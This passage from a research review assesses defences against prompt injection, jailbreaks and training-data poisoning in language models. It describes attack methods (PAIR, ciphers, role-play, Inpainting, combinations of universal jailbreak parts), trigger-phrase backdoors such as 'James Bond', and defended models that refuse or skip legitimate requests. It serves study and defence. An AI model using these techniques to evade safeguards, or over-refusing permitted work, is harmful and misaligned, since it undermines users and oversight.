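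The position bias explanation has a more serious problem for Llama. The prompt template in the paper's appendix puts the first question in the user's message and the second in the data field, a block labelled "input". StruQ and SecAlign train the model to ignore questions in that field. Skipping the second question is still a failure, because the trusted instruction asked for answers to both, but the test can't show whether the model skipped it because it came second or because it was in the data field.

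The Mistral template puts both questions in a single instruction block, so a difference in prompt field can't explain why Mistral with SecAlign refused 1.1% of first questions and 89.6% of second ones. This is the paper's best evidence that a question's position by itself affects whether the model refuses it.

The paper is also inconsistent about its undefended models. According to the main text, they were tested on both single and joined questions, but according to the appendix, their published scores come from single questions. If the appendix is right, the table compares undefended models on an easier format with defended models on a harder one. Li and colleagues partly address this problem in a further experiment, which gave Mistral, with and without StruQ, 173 prompts of five MMLU questions each. The undefended model kept answering at a steady rate, but the defended one answered far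 less often from the second question onwards.

This fits the shortcut that Chen and colleagues found in SecAlign, in which the model ignores whichever instruction comes last. A Llama-3.3-70B trained with every injection at the end returned nothing when asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment. Placing injections at random positions raised the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks it completed from 15.5% to 84.5%. Since nothing else in the training changed, this is strong evidence that the shortcut caused the failures.

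### Trigger words

For the second test, Li and colleagues planned to insert a word such as "sudo" or "override" into a harmless prompt. They would then compare the result with those for the original prompt and for a control containing a random technical term of similar length. Any difference would then come from the trigger word.

The main published comparison is weaker. It compares refusal on two ordinary collections of harmless prompts with refusal on 113 prompts from NotInject, a set of harmless prompts written to resemble attacks. Each of the 113 contains three trigger words, but the two groups could differ in many other ways. Li and colleagues say the control words had no comparable effect, but they give no figures for them.

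The paper makes a much better comparison for the separate detectors, which it calls prompt guards, by also testing them on the same 113 prompts with the trigger words removed.

| Prompt guard | Ordinary prompts flagged | Prompts with trigger words flagged | Same prompts without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
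| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The paper states that a single trigger word raises refusals by 40 to 50 points in both fine-tuned models and prompt guards. Its figures show a rise of that size only for ProtectAI v2 and Lakera Guard, and the prompts contain three trigger words, not one. Removing the words cut false alarms by 30 points for ProtectAI v2 but by only 11 for Lakera Guard, so they explain only part of the rise in both, and most of Lakera Guard's false alarms must have another cause. The deepset detector flagged nearly everything with or without the trigger words.

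The effects on the fine-tuned models were much smaller. Llama flagged 7.1% of the trigger-word prompts without a defence, 12.4% with StruQ and 15.9% with SecAlign. Mistral flagged 2.7% without a defence, 15.0% with StruQ and 0.0% with SecAlign. Mistral with StruQ had the largest increase over an undefended model, at 12.4 points, or 14 prompts, but it also flagged 11.0% of ordinary prompts.

(The gaps printed in the paper aren't comparable across its rows. For prompt guards, the gap is between trigger-word prompts and ordinary ones. For fine-tuned models, it is between the defended and undefended versions on trigger-word prompts.)

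These figures are also doubtful measures of refusal in the fine-tuned models. Li and colleagues asked the models whether each prompt was an injection and counted "YES" as a refusal. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to carry out the right instruction, not to classify prompts, so a model that answers "YES" might still have completed the task if asked to.

### Unfamiliar topics

The topic test was meant to compare harmless questions on familiar and unfamiliar topics. The published experiment includes only the unfamiliar group (GPQA, MMLU and AIME). It can show that a defence lowered accuracy on these benchmarks, but not that the unfamiliar topics caused the drop.

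| Average accuracy on GPQA, MMLU and AIME | Undefended | With StruQ | With SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 31.6% | 12.8% | 22.4% |
| Mistral | 23.3% | 12.1% | 10.1% |

The paper says SecAlign lowers Llama's average score by 3.1 points, but the average falls from 31.6 to 22.4, a drop of 9.2. Since 3.1 is about a third of 9.2, someone may have divided by the number of benchmarks, three, twice. Every model scored zero on AIME, so including it also makes every drop in the average smaller. Without AIME, Llama's average falls by about 14 points with SecAlign.

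A bigger problem is that the topic test seems to reuse the position test's results for joined questions, although according to the appendix it presents one question at a time. Five of its six averages match those from the position test, apart from rounding, and only Llama with StruQ differs. For example, Llama with SecAlign averaged 25.0% on GPQA, 42.2% on MMLU and 0.0% on AIME over both positions in the position test, and the mean of these scores is exactly the 22.4% reported for the topic test. If the results were reused, much of the apparent topic effect comes from models skipping the second question.

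The first question of each pair is a better measure of lost accuracy, since the models rarely skipped it on MMLU. Mistral's accuracy on these questions fell by about 15 points with either defence, while refusals stayed below 3%, so most of the loss came from wrong answers. Llama's accuracy fell by 8 points with StruQ and 13 with SecAlign. All the Llama percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests that only 200 pairs of questions were used. Each score would then have a standard error of over 3 points, so the 8-point loss could be partly due to chance.

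Li and colleagues also found that Llama with StruQ wrote shorter answers than the undefended model, and suggest that the defence suppresses reasoning. That could explain wrong answers to first questions. But if the comparison used joined prompts, the answers would be shorter simply because the model answered one question instead of two.

### Much smaller losses with Meta-SecAlign

Chen and colleagues report very different results for Meta-SecAlign. On Qwen3.6-27B, none of the seven measures of ordinary performance fell by more than 2.1 points. The table gives four of these measures, along with results for Llama-3.3-70B, which the team also trained with the older SecAlign. The SEP row gives the share of answers that a judge model preferred to those of a smaller Llama.

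| Harmless tasks | Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | With Meta-SecAlign | Llama-3.3-70B, undefended | With SecAlign | With Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90.0% | 89.7% | 86.3% | 85.8% | 85.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 81.3% | 79.3% | 50.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| SEP answer quality | 83.2% | 82.3% | 62.1% | 51.6% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo | 89.7% | 87.6% | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |

The two-point drops on Qwen amount to four GPQA questions out of 198 and two AgentDojo tasks out of 97, so they could easily be chance. Among the other models, the largest loss was 3.1 points, for Llama-4-Scout on GPQA. The jump in Llama-3.3-70B's AgentDojo score is specific to that model. Its undefended version often failed to produce a usable tool call or kept repeating calls, and Meta-SecAlign training happened to fix both problems, though Chen and colleagues couldn't establish why.

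The base model is one difference from Li and colleagues' study, but model size can't be the main reason the results differ. Meta-SecAlign lowered MMLU accuracy only from 72.0% to 71.7% on Llama-3.1-8B, which is about as large as the models they used.

The training recipe matters more, at least for agents. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B on answers from an older OpenAI model instead of its own, it completed only 15.5% of AgentDojo tasks, even with injections at random positions. But the recipe can't explain the MMLU results, because the older SecAlign also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by just 0.3 points. In Li and colleagues' test, SecAlign lowered Llama-3's score by 13 points on the first question and 32.5 on the second.

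Joining the questions accounts for the gap between 13 and 32.5 points but not for the 13 points, since a single question has no second question to skip. Part of the 13 points may come from prompt format. Chen and colleagues ran MMLU and GPQA without the chat format that separates instructions from data, so no question was in a data field, and the behaviour that the defence trains may hardly have been triggered. The two groups also tested different copies of SecAlign on different versions of Llama.

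The two sets of results are consistent, because a defended model can keep nearly all of its accuracy on single questions and still ignore a legitimate request in the data field. Nobody has reported a joined-question test of Meta-SecAlign. It would be easy to run by giving the defended and undefended models the same pairs of questions, once with both in the instruction field and once with the second in the data field.

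Chen and colleagues tested one related case by putting 804 imperative sentences in the data field and asking Llama-3.3-70B to rewrite each one more concisely. The undefended model rewrote 19.8% of them correctly, often following the sentence instead, while the defended model rewrote 78.9% correctly. Meta-SecAlign therefore doesn't make a model ignore instruction-like text altogether. However, this task only requires the model to treat an instruction as text. Tasks where the user wants the model to act on something in the data, as in *AgentDyn*, are harder.

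### NotInject and XSTest

The trigger-word prompts come from NotInject, a dataset introduced in *InjecGuard* (2024). *InjecGuard* ranked words by how often they occur in known injections and in ordinary prompts, then selected those that ranked much higher in the injections. It discarded unsuitable words and used a language model to write harmless prompts around the rest. The dataset has 339 prompts, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words.

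A small change to a detector can clearly affect the number of false alarms. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), adding one detector to a set of pattern-matching rules raised false alarms from 3 prompts to 13. The new detector flagged harmless requests, such as one for instructions for a chemistry demonstration.

Akinrele and Gowda mixed the harmless prompts in NotInject with an equal number of attacks and tested LLM Guard, a tool that uses the ProtectAI v2 classifier. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of the harmless prompts, LLM Guard caught about one attack in 339. Its F1 score, averaged over attacks and harmless prompts, was 0.45 on this mixture and 0.72 on a more conventional injection benchmark. The two tests also used different attacks, so the harmless prompts may not explain the whole difference.

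NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector that never flags anything gets a perfect score. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) used it to test guard models, which screen prompts and responses for harmful content. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, raised no false alarms, while three others raised more of them as the number of trigger words grew. LLaDA-Guard's result is hard to interpret because the model learned to recognise harmful content, not injections. It may have passed because it interpreted the prompts correctly, or because instruction-like wording is irrelevant to its task.

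*XSTest* (2023) addresses this problem by combining 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, with 200 unsafe ones made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, such as how to kill a person. A model that answers everything scores perfectly on the safe questions but fails on the unsafe ones.

Lek and colleagues used XSTest and PHTest. PHTest has only harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as "how to kill a mosquito". The last column averages F1 over six benchmarks, including XSTest.

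| Guard model | XSTest, F1 | PHTest, harmless prompts allowed | Six benchmarks, mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 94.6 | 77.0% | 84.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 90.8 | 80.2% | 82.8 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 88.8 | 87.9% | 84.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 88.4 | 94.8% | 78.1 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 41.2 | 98.0% | 35.7 |

WildGuard has the best XSTest score of the thirteen models in the study, yet it blocks 23% of the harmless prompts in PHTest. A good result on one set of harmless prompts that look harmful therefore does not guarantee a good result on another. ShieldGemma 27B has the best PHTest score mainly because it flags so little, as its F1 scores show.

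Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page, which records answers from 81 language models, lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models well.

### When the lookalikes become training data

Training on harmless lookalikes is the obvious remedy for false alarms, and Shire and Kim tested whether it transfers. They collected 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and similar subjects, 600 written for the study and 872 from three public collections of conversations and instructions. They then trained two detectors with and without 419 extra lookalikes, five times each.

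| Harmless prompts flagged | Before | After adding lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, prompts written for the study | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa, prompts from public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT, prompts written for the study | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT, prompts from public collections | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The extra training almost eliminated false alarms on the study's own prompts, which resemble the added ones in style, but did nothing for DeBERTa on the public prompts. DistilBERT's improvement there varied too much between training runs to be certain. Increasing the number of added lookalikes from 100 to 200, 300 or 419 made little difference. A developer who checked only the study's own prompts would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved, because those prompts were no longer a held-out test once similar ones had been added to the training data.

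Raising the blocking threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the DeBERTa detector is usually very confident in its false alarms. Shire and Kim tried every threshold that kept F1 on familiar data at 0.95 or above. The lowest false-alarm rate they reached on the public prompts averaged 22.6%, more than twice their target of 10%.

The false alarm rate also varied by source. Before the extra training, DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18.3% from OpenAssistant and 4.7% from Dolly. Its harmless training data included rewritten prompts from OpenAssistant and Dolly but nothing from LMSYS, so the rate was highest for the unfamiliar source. Wording had a larger effect than source. The detector flagged 59.1% of public prompts with instruction-like phrases such as "act as a" and 24.7% of the others. The source still made some difference after Shire and Kim accounted for wording.

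These rates apply to prompts chosen for their security-related subjects, so false alarms would presumably be much rarer in ordinary traffic. Shire and Kim did not try adding lookalikes from public collections to the training data. That might work better, but a fair test would require another collection that the detector had never seen.

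## Jailbreak training tested on unseen attacks

Jailbreak tests mostly keep the model's task the same and change the attack, whereas the prompt-injection tests changed the task from one benchmark to the next. The model should always refuse a harmful request, and the tests vary how the attacker words or disguises it. A defence generalises if a model trained on some attacks also refuses harmful requests worded or disguised in other ways.

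### Why a reworded request gets through

The standard defence is refusal training. Developers fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with short refusals, and add ordinary requests with helpful answers so that it doesn't refuse everything. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 base models this way. Their larger training set had 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 ordinary ones, and GPT-4o wrote all the answers.

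The team tested the models on plain harmful requests, which resemble the training data, and on five attacks unlike that data: role-play prompts shared online, ciphers, rewording in the past tense, persuasive arguments, and PAIR, in which a second model keeps revising the prompt based on the target's answers. The table compares refusal training with the team's own method, which trains the model to reason using written guidelines.

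| Attack success rate | 8B, refusal training | 8B, guidelines | 70B, refusal training | 70B, guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Role-play prompts | 45.5% | 4.0% | 70.0% | 4.0% |
| Ciphers | 58.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 19.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 38.0% |
| PAIR | 96.0% | 68.0% | 94.0% | 58.0% |

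Refusal training nearly solves the held-in test and fails on much of the rest. More data of the same kind didn't reliably help. When the team went from 800 harmful requests to 5,000, the 8B model's failures on past-tense requests fell from 66% to 50%, but its failures on role-play prompts rose from 31.5% to 45.5%. (The share of harmful requests in the mix also fell, from 24% to 14%, which may explain part of the rise.)

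In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of a request's structure by keeping its meaning fixed. For example, they compared single-turn requests with the same requests spread over several turns, and originals with translations. Safety outcomes differed between structures.

Wang and colleagues tested whether their models lacked the knowledge to refuse or had it but didn't use it. They sampled $N$ answers to each attack and counted the attack as successful only if none was safe. For the 8B model, persuasion attacks succeeded 92% of the time with one answer, 64% with eight answers and 32% with 64 answers. On role-play prompts, the rate fell from 45.5% to 5%. They conclude that the model knows enough about safety, but that refusal training doesn't get it to use that knowledge consistently.

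The experiment shows that the model can refuse most of these prompts, but sampling more answers would cause some of the fall even if the model could not recognise harm. If a model refused at random 5% of the time, the chance that all of its answers were harmful would be $0.95^8 \approx 66\%$ for eight answers and $0.95^{64} \approx 4\%$ for 64. Repeating the experiment on harmless requests would help to distinguish random refusals from recognition of harm, since a model that recognises harm should refuse those requests far less often.

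Their second piece of evidence comes from inside the model. They use an informal version of a known bound on how well a model transfers between two sources of data:

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \le \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the attack success rate, $d$ measures how differently the model represents training and test prompts internally, and $\lambda$ is an error that training can't remove. In plots of the refusal-trained model's activations, plain harmful requests formed a group apart from ordinary ones, while the unseen attacks overlapped with the ordinary requests. This is consistent with the model having learned a shortcut based on what plain harmful requests look like, but it doesn't prove that, because the bound only limits the test error, so a large $d$ allows many failures but doesn't cause them.

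### Training the model to reason by guidelines

The team's remedy replaces the short refusals with worked reasoning:

1. They put a set of guidelines in front of each harmful request and have GPT-4o answer it. The guidelines ask for step-by-step reasoning, a check of that reasoning, a safety score, and a final answer that depends on the score.
2. One model checks that the reasoning follows the guidelines and another checks that the answer is a refusal. The team discards the examples that fail.
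3. They delete the guidelines from the prompts and fine-tune on what remains, so that the model learns to reason this way unprompted.

The average success rate of the first four unseen attacks in the table fell by 45 percentage points on the 8B model and 54 on the 70B model. The paper reports 46.3 and 54.8, slightly more than its table supports. Plain reasoning produced only some of the gain. In a smaller experiment, it cut the success rate of cipher attacks from 50% to 2.5%, but that of role-play prompts only from 31.5% to 30%. Adding the self-check and the rule about the final answer lowered the role-play rate to 4.5%.

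PAIR remained the hardest attack. Wang and colleagues found that most successful attempts invented a role or scenario, so they added a guideline about this to the prompt at test time. PAIR's success rate then fell from 68% to 14% on the 8B model and from 58% to 4% on the 70B model. PAIR was then no longer a held-out attack, because the researchers had written the guideline after reading its results. The comparison with refusal training is still informative, since the same guideline made no difference to the refusal-trained 8B model and lowered the rate on the refusal-trained 70B model only from 94% to 84%.

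The guidelines did not harm average performance on coding, mathematics and tool use, but those tasks contain few requests that could be mistaken for attacks. Two methods that train the model's internal activations directly were stronger defences. On Llama-3-8B, persuasion succeeded 2% of the time against latent adversarial training (LAT) and 4% against circuit breakers, compared with 26% against the guideline method. Both look close to a full solution on these attacks.

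### The coverage argument

A later test gives a very different picture of them. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, found an attack that succeeded 94% of the time against LAT and 92% against circuit breakers, also on Llama-3-8B. They blame the data that such defences train on, and state the problem with two risks. The first is the one that developers care about:

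$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

The second is the one that training can actually minimise:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{emp}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, $q$ is the full distribution of natural language, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a finite training set. The robust loss $\ell_{\text{rob}}$ is the worst-case loss within the attacker's limits, as in the min-max objective.

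A defence can therefore fail in two ways. Its training may not find the worst change near each prompt, or the training prompts may leave out large parts of $q$. Most research addresses the first problem. To save computation, many methods alter the embeddings of the prompt's words instead of searching for real wordings. This covers the neighbourhood of each training prompt thoroughly, but a translation or past-tense version of the same request can lie well outside every neighbourhood, so searching them more thoroughly won't find it.

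Hu and colleagues' method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), tries to supply the missing prompts. It generates them with a diffusion language model. Unlike an ordinary language model, which writes from left to right, a diffusion model can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, so it can work backwards from a given answer to questions that might have led to it. For each harmful request in its training set, DAT generates 1,000 varied prompts and keeps the 16 (1,600 in all) that work best against the undefended model. It then trains the model on these prompts with altered embeddings, lowering the probability of the harmful answer and raising that of a refusal. A further training term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary conversations.

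The paper proves that if the robust loss never exceeds $M$ and the generated prompts differ from the real distribution by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, the risk on generated data is within $2M\varepsilon$ of the true risk. But nobody has measured $\varepsilon$ for natural language. DAT also trains on the 16 most successful prompts per request rather than a random sample from the generator, so the theorem supports DAT's general idea more than its exact procedure.

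The team tested each defence on 100 requests from another benchmark. "Random variations" tries many small random edits of a prompt, and GCG automatically searches for text to add to the request. Inpainting is the attack that broke LAT and circuit breakers. CAT trains only with altered embeddings, while MixAT also uses real rewordings.

| Attack success rate, Llama-3-8B | GCG | PAIR | Random variations | Plain requests | Inpainting | Any of the five |
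|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT, with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |
| DAT without altered embeddings | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |

Inpainting was a new attack for the four older defences, so its success against them is good evidence that their training left large gaps. The evidence that DAT closes such gaps is weaker because, although the test requests were new to DAT, its training data came from the same technique that Inpainting uses to generate prompts.

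On the four attacks other than Inpainting, DAT's average is 4.5% and MixAT's is 2.5%. Without Inpainting, the any-attack score would be between 8% and 18% for DAT and between 4% and 10% for MixAT. The lower limit is the score of the best single attack, and the upper limit is the sum of all four, which assumes that no two attacks break the same request. So DAT's large lead depends on Inpainting, the one attack it trained for. None of the five attacks is a translation or a past-tense rewording, the failures that motivate the paper. Testing those would be a fairer trial of the coverage argument.

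Hu and colleagues also varied the number and quality of training prompts. Inpainting succeeded 54% of the time after training on one strong prompt per request, 22% after training on 16 different strong ones, and 61% after training on 16 weak ones, which rarely worked even on an undefended model. The weak prompts' smaller benefit, despite their number, fits the refusal-training result, where six times as many plain requests brought no consistent gain, but this comparison also used only Inpainting.

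### Earlier attacks, later attacks and known parts

Splitting attacks by date better reflects a developer's position, since developers can't train on future jailbreaks. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested a detector this way in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The detector, trained only on the first month of data, missed 0.2% of attacks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

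The true decline on new attacks may be steeper. For part of the dataset, the team drew each day's jailbreaks from a public website in proportion to their votes at the time, so a popular early jailbreak could reappear in later months. A stricter test would count only attacks that first appeared after the training period.

The attacks changed slowly enough for the detector to keep up without new human labels. When Piet and colleagues retrained it every week on its own past decisions, it missed 0.3% of attacks instead of 4%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. This can work only if each week's attacks look much like the previous week's. The data also leaves out the hardest cases, because people wrote all the attacks by hand, each attack used a single message, and none of the attackers was trying to evade this detector.

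Later attacks often resemble earlier ones because attackers reuse parts. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 such parts, mostly adapted from public sources. These include personas, appeals to authority, translations and encodings, and they can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. In July 2026, the team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts on four flagship models. They called a combination universal if it worked on over 75% of requests in at least one of five dangerous subject areas.

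| Universal jailbreaks found | Random (of 1,000) | Expert-guided (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues caution that the zero success rates don't guarantee security. If the random combinations were a fair sample, finding no working jailbreaks in 1,000 is compatible with a success rate of about 0.3%, or 300,000 working jailbreaks out of 100 million. The test also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

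"Unseen attack" can mean an unseen prompt, an unseen combination of known parts, an unseen part or an unseen mechanism, and each is a harder test than the one before. If a model has trained on personas and on translations but never on both together, an attack that combines them is only partly held out. Such a test can show whether the model can combine what it learned separately, but not how it would handle a new kind of trick.

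In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) present a defence that leaves a model's weights unchanged and learns to strengthen or weaken a fifth of its attention heads, the components that move information between words. They trained it on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG, then tested it on nine attacks, six of them unseen. With 15 harmful and 15 harmless training examples, five models rejected 96.6% of attacks on average, up from 71.2% without the defence.

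Five of the six unseen attacks, however, use a model's gradients to search for adversarial text, as GCG does, and one of them extends GCG. *SoK*, a review of the field (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), sorts jailbreaks into seven types by their main mechanism. Under that scheme, those five attacks would share a type with GCG, and PAIR would be the only unseen attack of an unseen type. Withholding whole types from training would be a stricter test, as withholding whole attack categories was for detectors.

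### Averages and any-attack scores

With several attacks in a test, researchers have to combine the results. Let $s_{ik}$ be 1 if attack $k$ succeeds on request $i$ and 0 if it fails, for $n$ requests and $K$ attacks. The two usual summaries are

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{ik} \qquad\qquad \text{any-attack} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{k}\, s_{ik}$$

The average describes an attacker who picks one attack at random. The any-attack score describes one who tries them all and needs only one to work. **Invented** results for ten requests show how far apart they can be:

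| | Attack A breaks | Attack B breaks | Attack C breaks | Average | Any-attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | Requests 1, 2 | Requests 1, 2 | Requests 1, 2 | 20% | 20% |
| Defence 2 | Requests 1, 2 | Requests 3, 4 | Requests 5, 6 | 20% | 60% |

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, proposed the any-attack score, which they called the "at least one" attack success rate. Their defence rewords harmful requests persuasively and then alters the embeddings of the reworded versions, so the training covers embeddings near both plain and disguised requests. They tested it on 40 requests, using plain prompts and six attacks. Of these attacks, only persuasion was part of MixAT's standard training. The averages below come from their scores for each attack. The last column gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding XSTest prompts that the model answered.

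| Llama-3-8B | Average over seven tests | Any-attack | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48.2% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| CAT | 22.9% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| LAT, as released | 11.4% | 40.0% | 63.6% |
| MixAT | 3.9% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| MixAT, with GCG in training | 2.1% | 15.0% | 47.6% |

CAT halves the average attack success rate, but the number of requests that at least one attack breaks (the any-attack score) falls by only three out of 40. The average falls because CAT stops some attacks almost completely, which hardly matters to an attacker who can switch to PAIR. PAIR succeeded 70% of the time against CAT and 67.5% against the undefended model.

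MixAT does much better on both measures, and most of its gains are on attacks it didn't train on. GCG was its main weakness, with a 22.5% success rate. Including GCG in training reduced this to 2.5%, but GCG was then no longer an unseen attack. The standard version also refused 60% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

The timing of the training attacks also mattered, because a fixed set of attacks becomes outdated during training as well as after it. When the team generated all the attacks in advance against the original model, instead of renewing them as the model changed, the any-attack score on Llama-3-8B rose from 25% to 52.5%.

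The any-attack score is also coarse, because with 40 requests each one is worth 2.5 points. The paper reports 12.5% for MixAT on another model, Zephyr-7B, in its text but 15% in its table, a difference of one request. The automatic judge's mistakes also accumulate across attacks. If it wrongly labelled 1% of safe answers harmful, independently each time, seven tests would produce a false any-attack score of about 7%.

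The any-attack score depends on which attacks are tested, so two papers' scores are rarely comparable. MixAT trained with GCG scored 15% in Dékány and colleagues' test on Llama-3-8B and 77% in Hu and colleagues' test. The tests also used different requests and judges, but Inpainting, an attack absent from the first test, accounts for the entire 77% in the second.

### The limit of a fixed list

Adding an attack to the list can raise an any-attack score but can't lower it. The score is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker who isn't limited to the list could achieve, and a low score may only mean that the list is missing an attack that works. Adaptive attacks give a better idea of the worst case. Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that adaptive attacks overcame twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

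Defences can keep some of their effect against unseen attacks. Obidov and colleagues ran adaptive versions of GCG and PAIR against models trained with their method on plain requests alone. The models rejected 85.2% of these attacks on average, up from 59.2% without the defence. About 15% still got through, compared with 3% on the fixed list.

Adaptive attacks can also change which defence looks best. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of teaching a model to treat a disguised prompt like its plain version, by training either its answers or its internal activations to match. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, fixed prompt injections from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time against answer training and 29.6% against activation training. An attacker trained on each defended model,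 using a different benchmark, succeeded 57.4% of the time against answer training and 37.0% against activation training.

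## Defences against harmful training data, tested on other tasks

When an attack comes through the training data, both the harm and the defence can generalise. A model that learns a harmful behaviour from examples of one task may also show it on tasks the examples didn't cover. Researchers therefore have to test a defence on other tasks, even if they know exactly which data was harmful.

### How poison spreads to unseen tasks

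Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. Instruction tuning fine-tunes a language model on many tasks written as instructions, so that it can also follow instructions for new tasks. The team used 756 training tasks and 119 held-out tasks from other categories. In some of the training tasks, they planted examples that contained a trigger phrase, such as "James Bond", and gave that phrase as the target answer.

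When the phrase appeared in a held-out task, the poisoned model often wrote only a character or two, and its score fell by 39.3 points on average. Inserting the phrase also made some of the reference answers wrong, which lowered an unpoisoned model's score by about 8 points, so roughly 31 points of the drop were due to the poison.

Without the trigger phrase, the poisoned model scored 47.4 and the unpoisoned one 46.2, so a developer comparing them on ordinary held-out tasks would have preferred the poisoned model. Held-out accuracy can't reveal a hidden trigger, however many tasks the test includes, unless one of them happens to contain the trigger.

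Spreading the poison over more tasks made the attack much stronger. The drop was between 42.9 and 46.0 points when 756 poisoned examples were spread over 36 training tasks, compared with 10.6 points, barely more than the unpoisoned model's, when the same number were in two tasks. A defence tested against poison in one or two tasks may therefore have faced a very weak attack.

Further training on other tasks does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) poisoned only the instructions and left every label correct. On film reviews, the attack succeeded 99.3% of the time, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed at 95.6%. The backdoor also affected the models' outputs on 15 datasets they had not been trained on. When the team fine-tuned the poisoned models on a different dataset, attack success fell by at most about 20 percentage points, and often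 did not fall at all.

They also found that the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had already trained on human feedback, was harder to poison than the base version. The attack success rate on film reviews was 76.3% for the chat version and 96.5% for the base version. On hate speech, the rates were 45.6% and 83.3%. The safety training came before the poisoning, so the experiment doesn't show that safety training removes an existing backdoor.

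### Filtering the data or training less

Wan and colleagues tried three defences against a second attack, which made a model classify any text mentioning "James Bond" as positive. They put 100 mislabelled examples into five training datasets and tested on 13 held-out tasks, such as detecting insults and rating products.

| Defence | Negative texts with the trigger judged positive | Ordinary accuracy lost |
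|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | |
| Remove the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss and retrain | 35.2% | 3.0% |
| Stop after two passes over the data instead of ten | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Cut the learning rate to a tenth | 29.9% | 8.0% |

All three defences rely on the model learning poisoned examples later than the rest because they are unusual. After two passes through the training data, many poisoned examples still have a high loss. Removing the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss removes half of the poisoned ones.

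The defence is sensitive to how long the model has been trained, though. Removing half the poison would have meant discarding 53.2% of the data with a model trained for six passes, and 22.4% with one not yet fine-tuned. The team could find the right point in training because they knew which examples were poisoned. A developer doesn't know which examples are poisoned, or even whether any are, and so has to decide how much accuracy to give up for protection that may not be needed.

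### Attack success, spillover and ordinary ability

Some poison needs no trigger phrase because the task itself sets it off. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, taught models to work a chosen item, such as the name of a country, into every poem they wrote while behaving normally on other tasks. They measure the attack in two places. Let $S(x)$ be 1 if the model's answer to instruction $x$ contains the planted item and 0 if it doesn't. Then

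$$\text{ASR} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{T}_{\text{target}}}[S(x)] \qquad\qquad \text{SOR} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{T}_{\text{benign}}}[S(x)]$$

The spillover rate (SOR) uses the same detector as the attack success rate, but on 50 harmless tasks that were not in the training data. A third measure, benign utility, compares the poisoned model with the original on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

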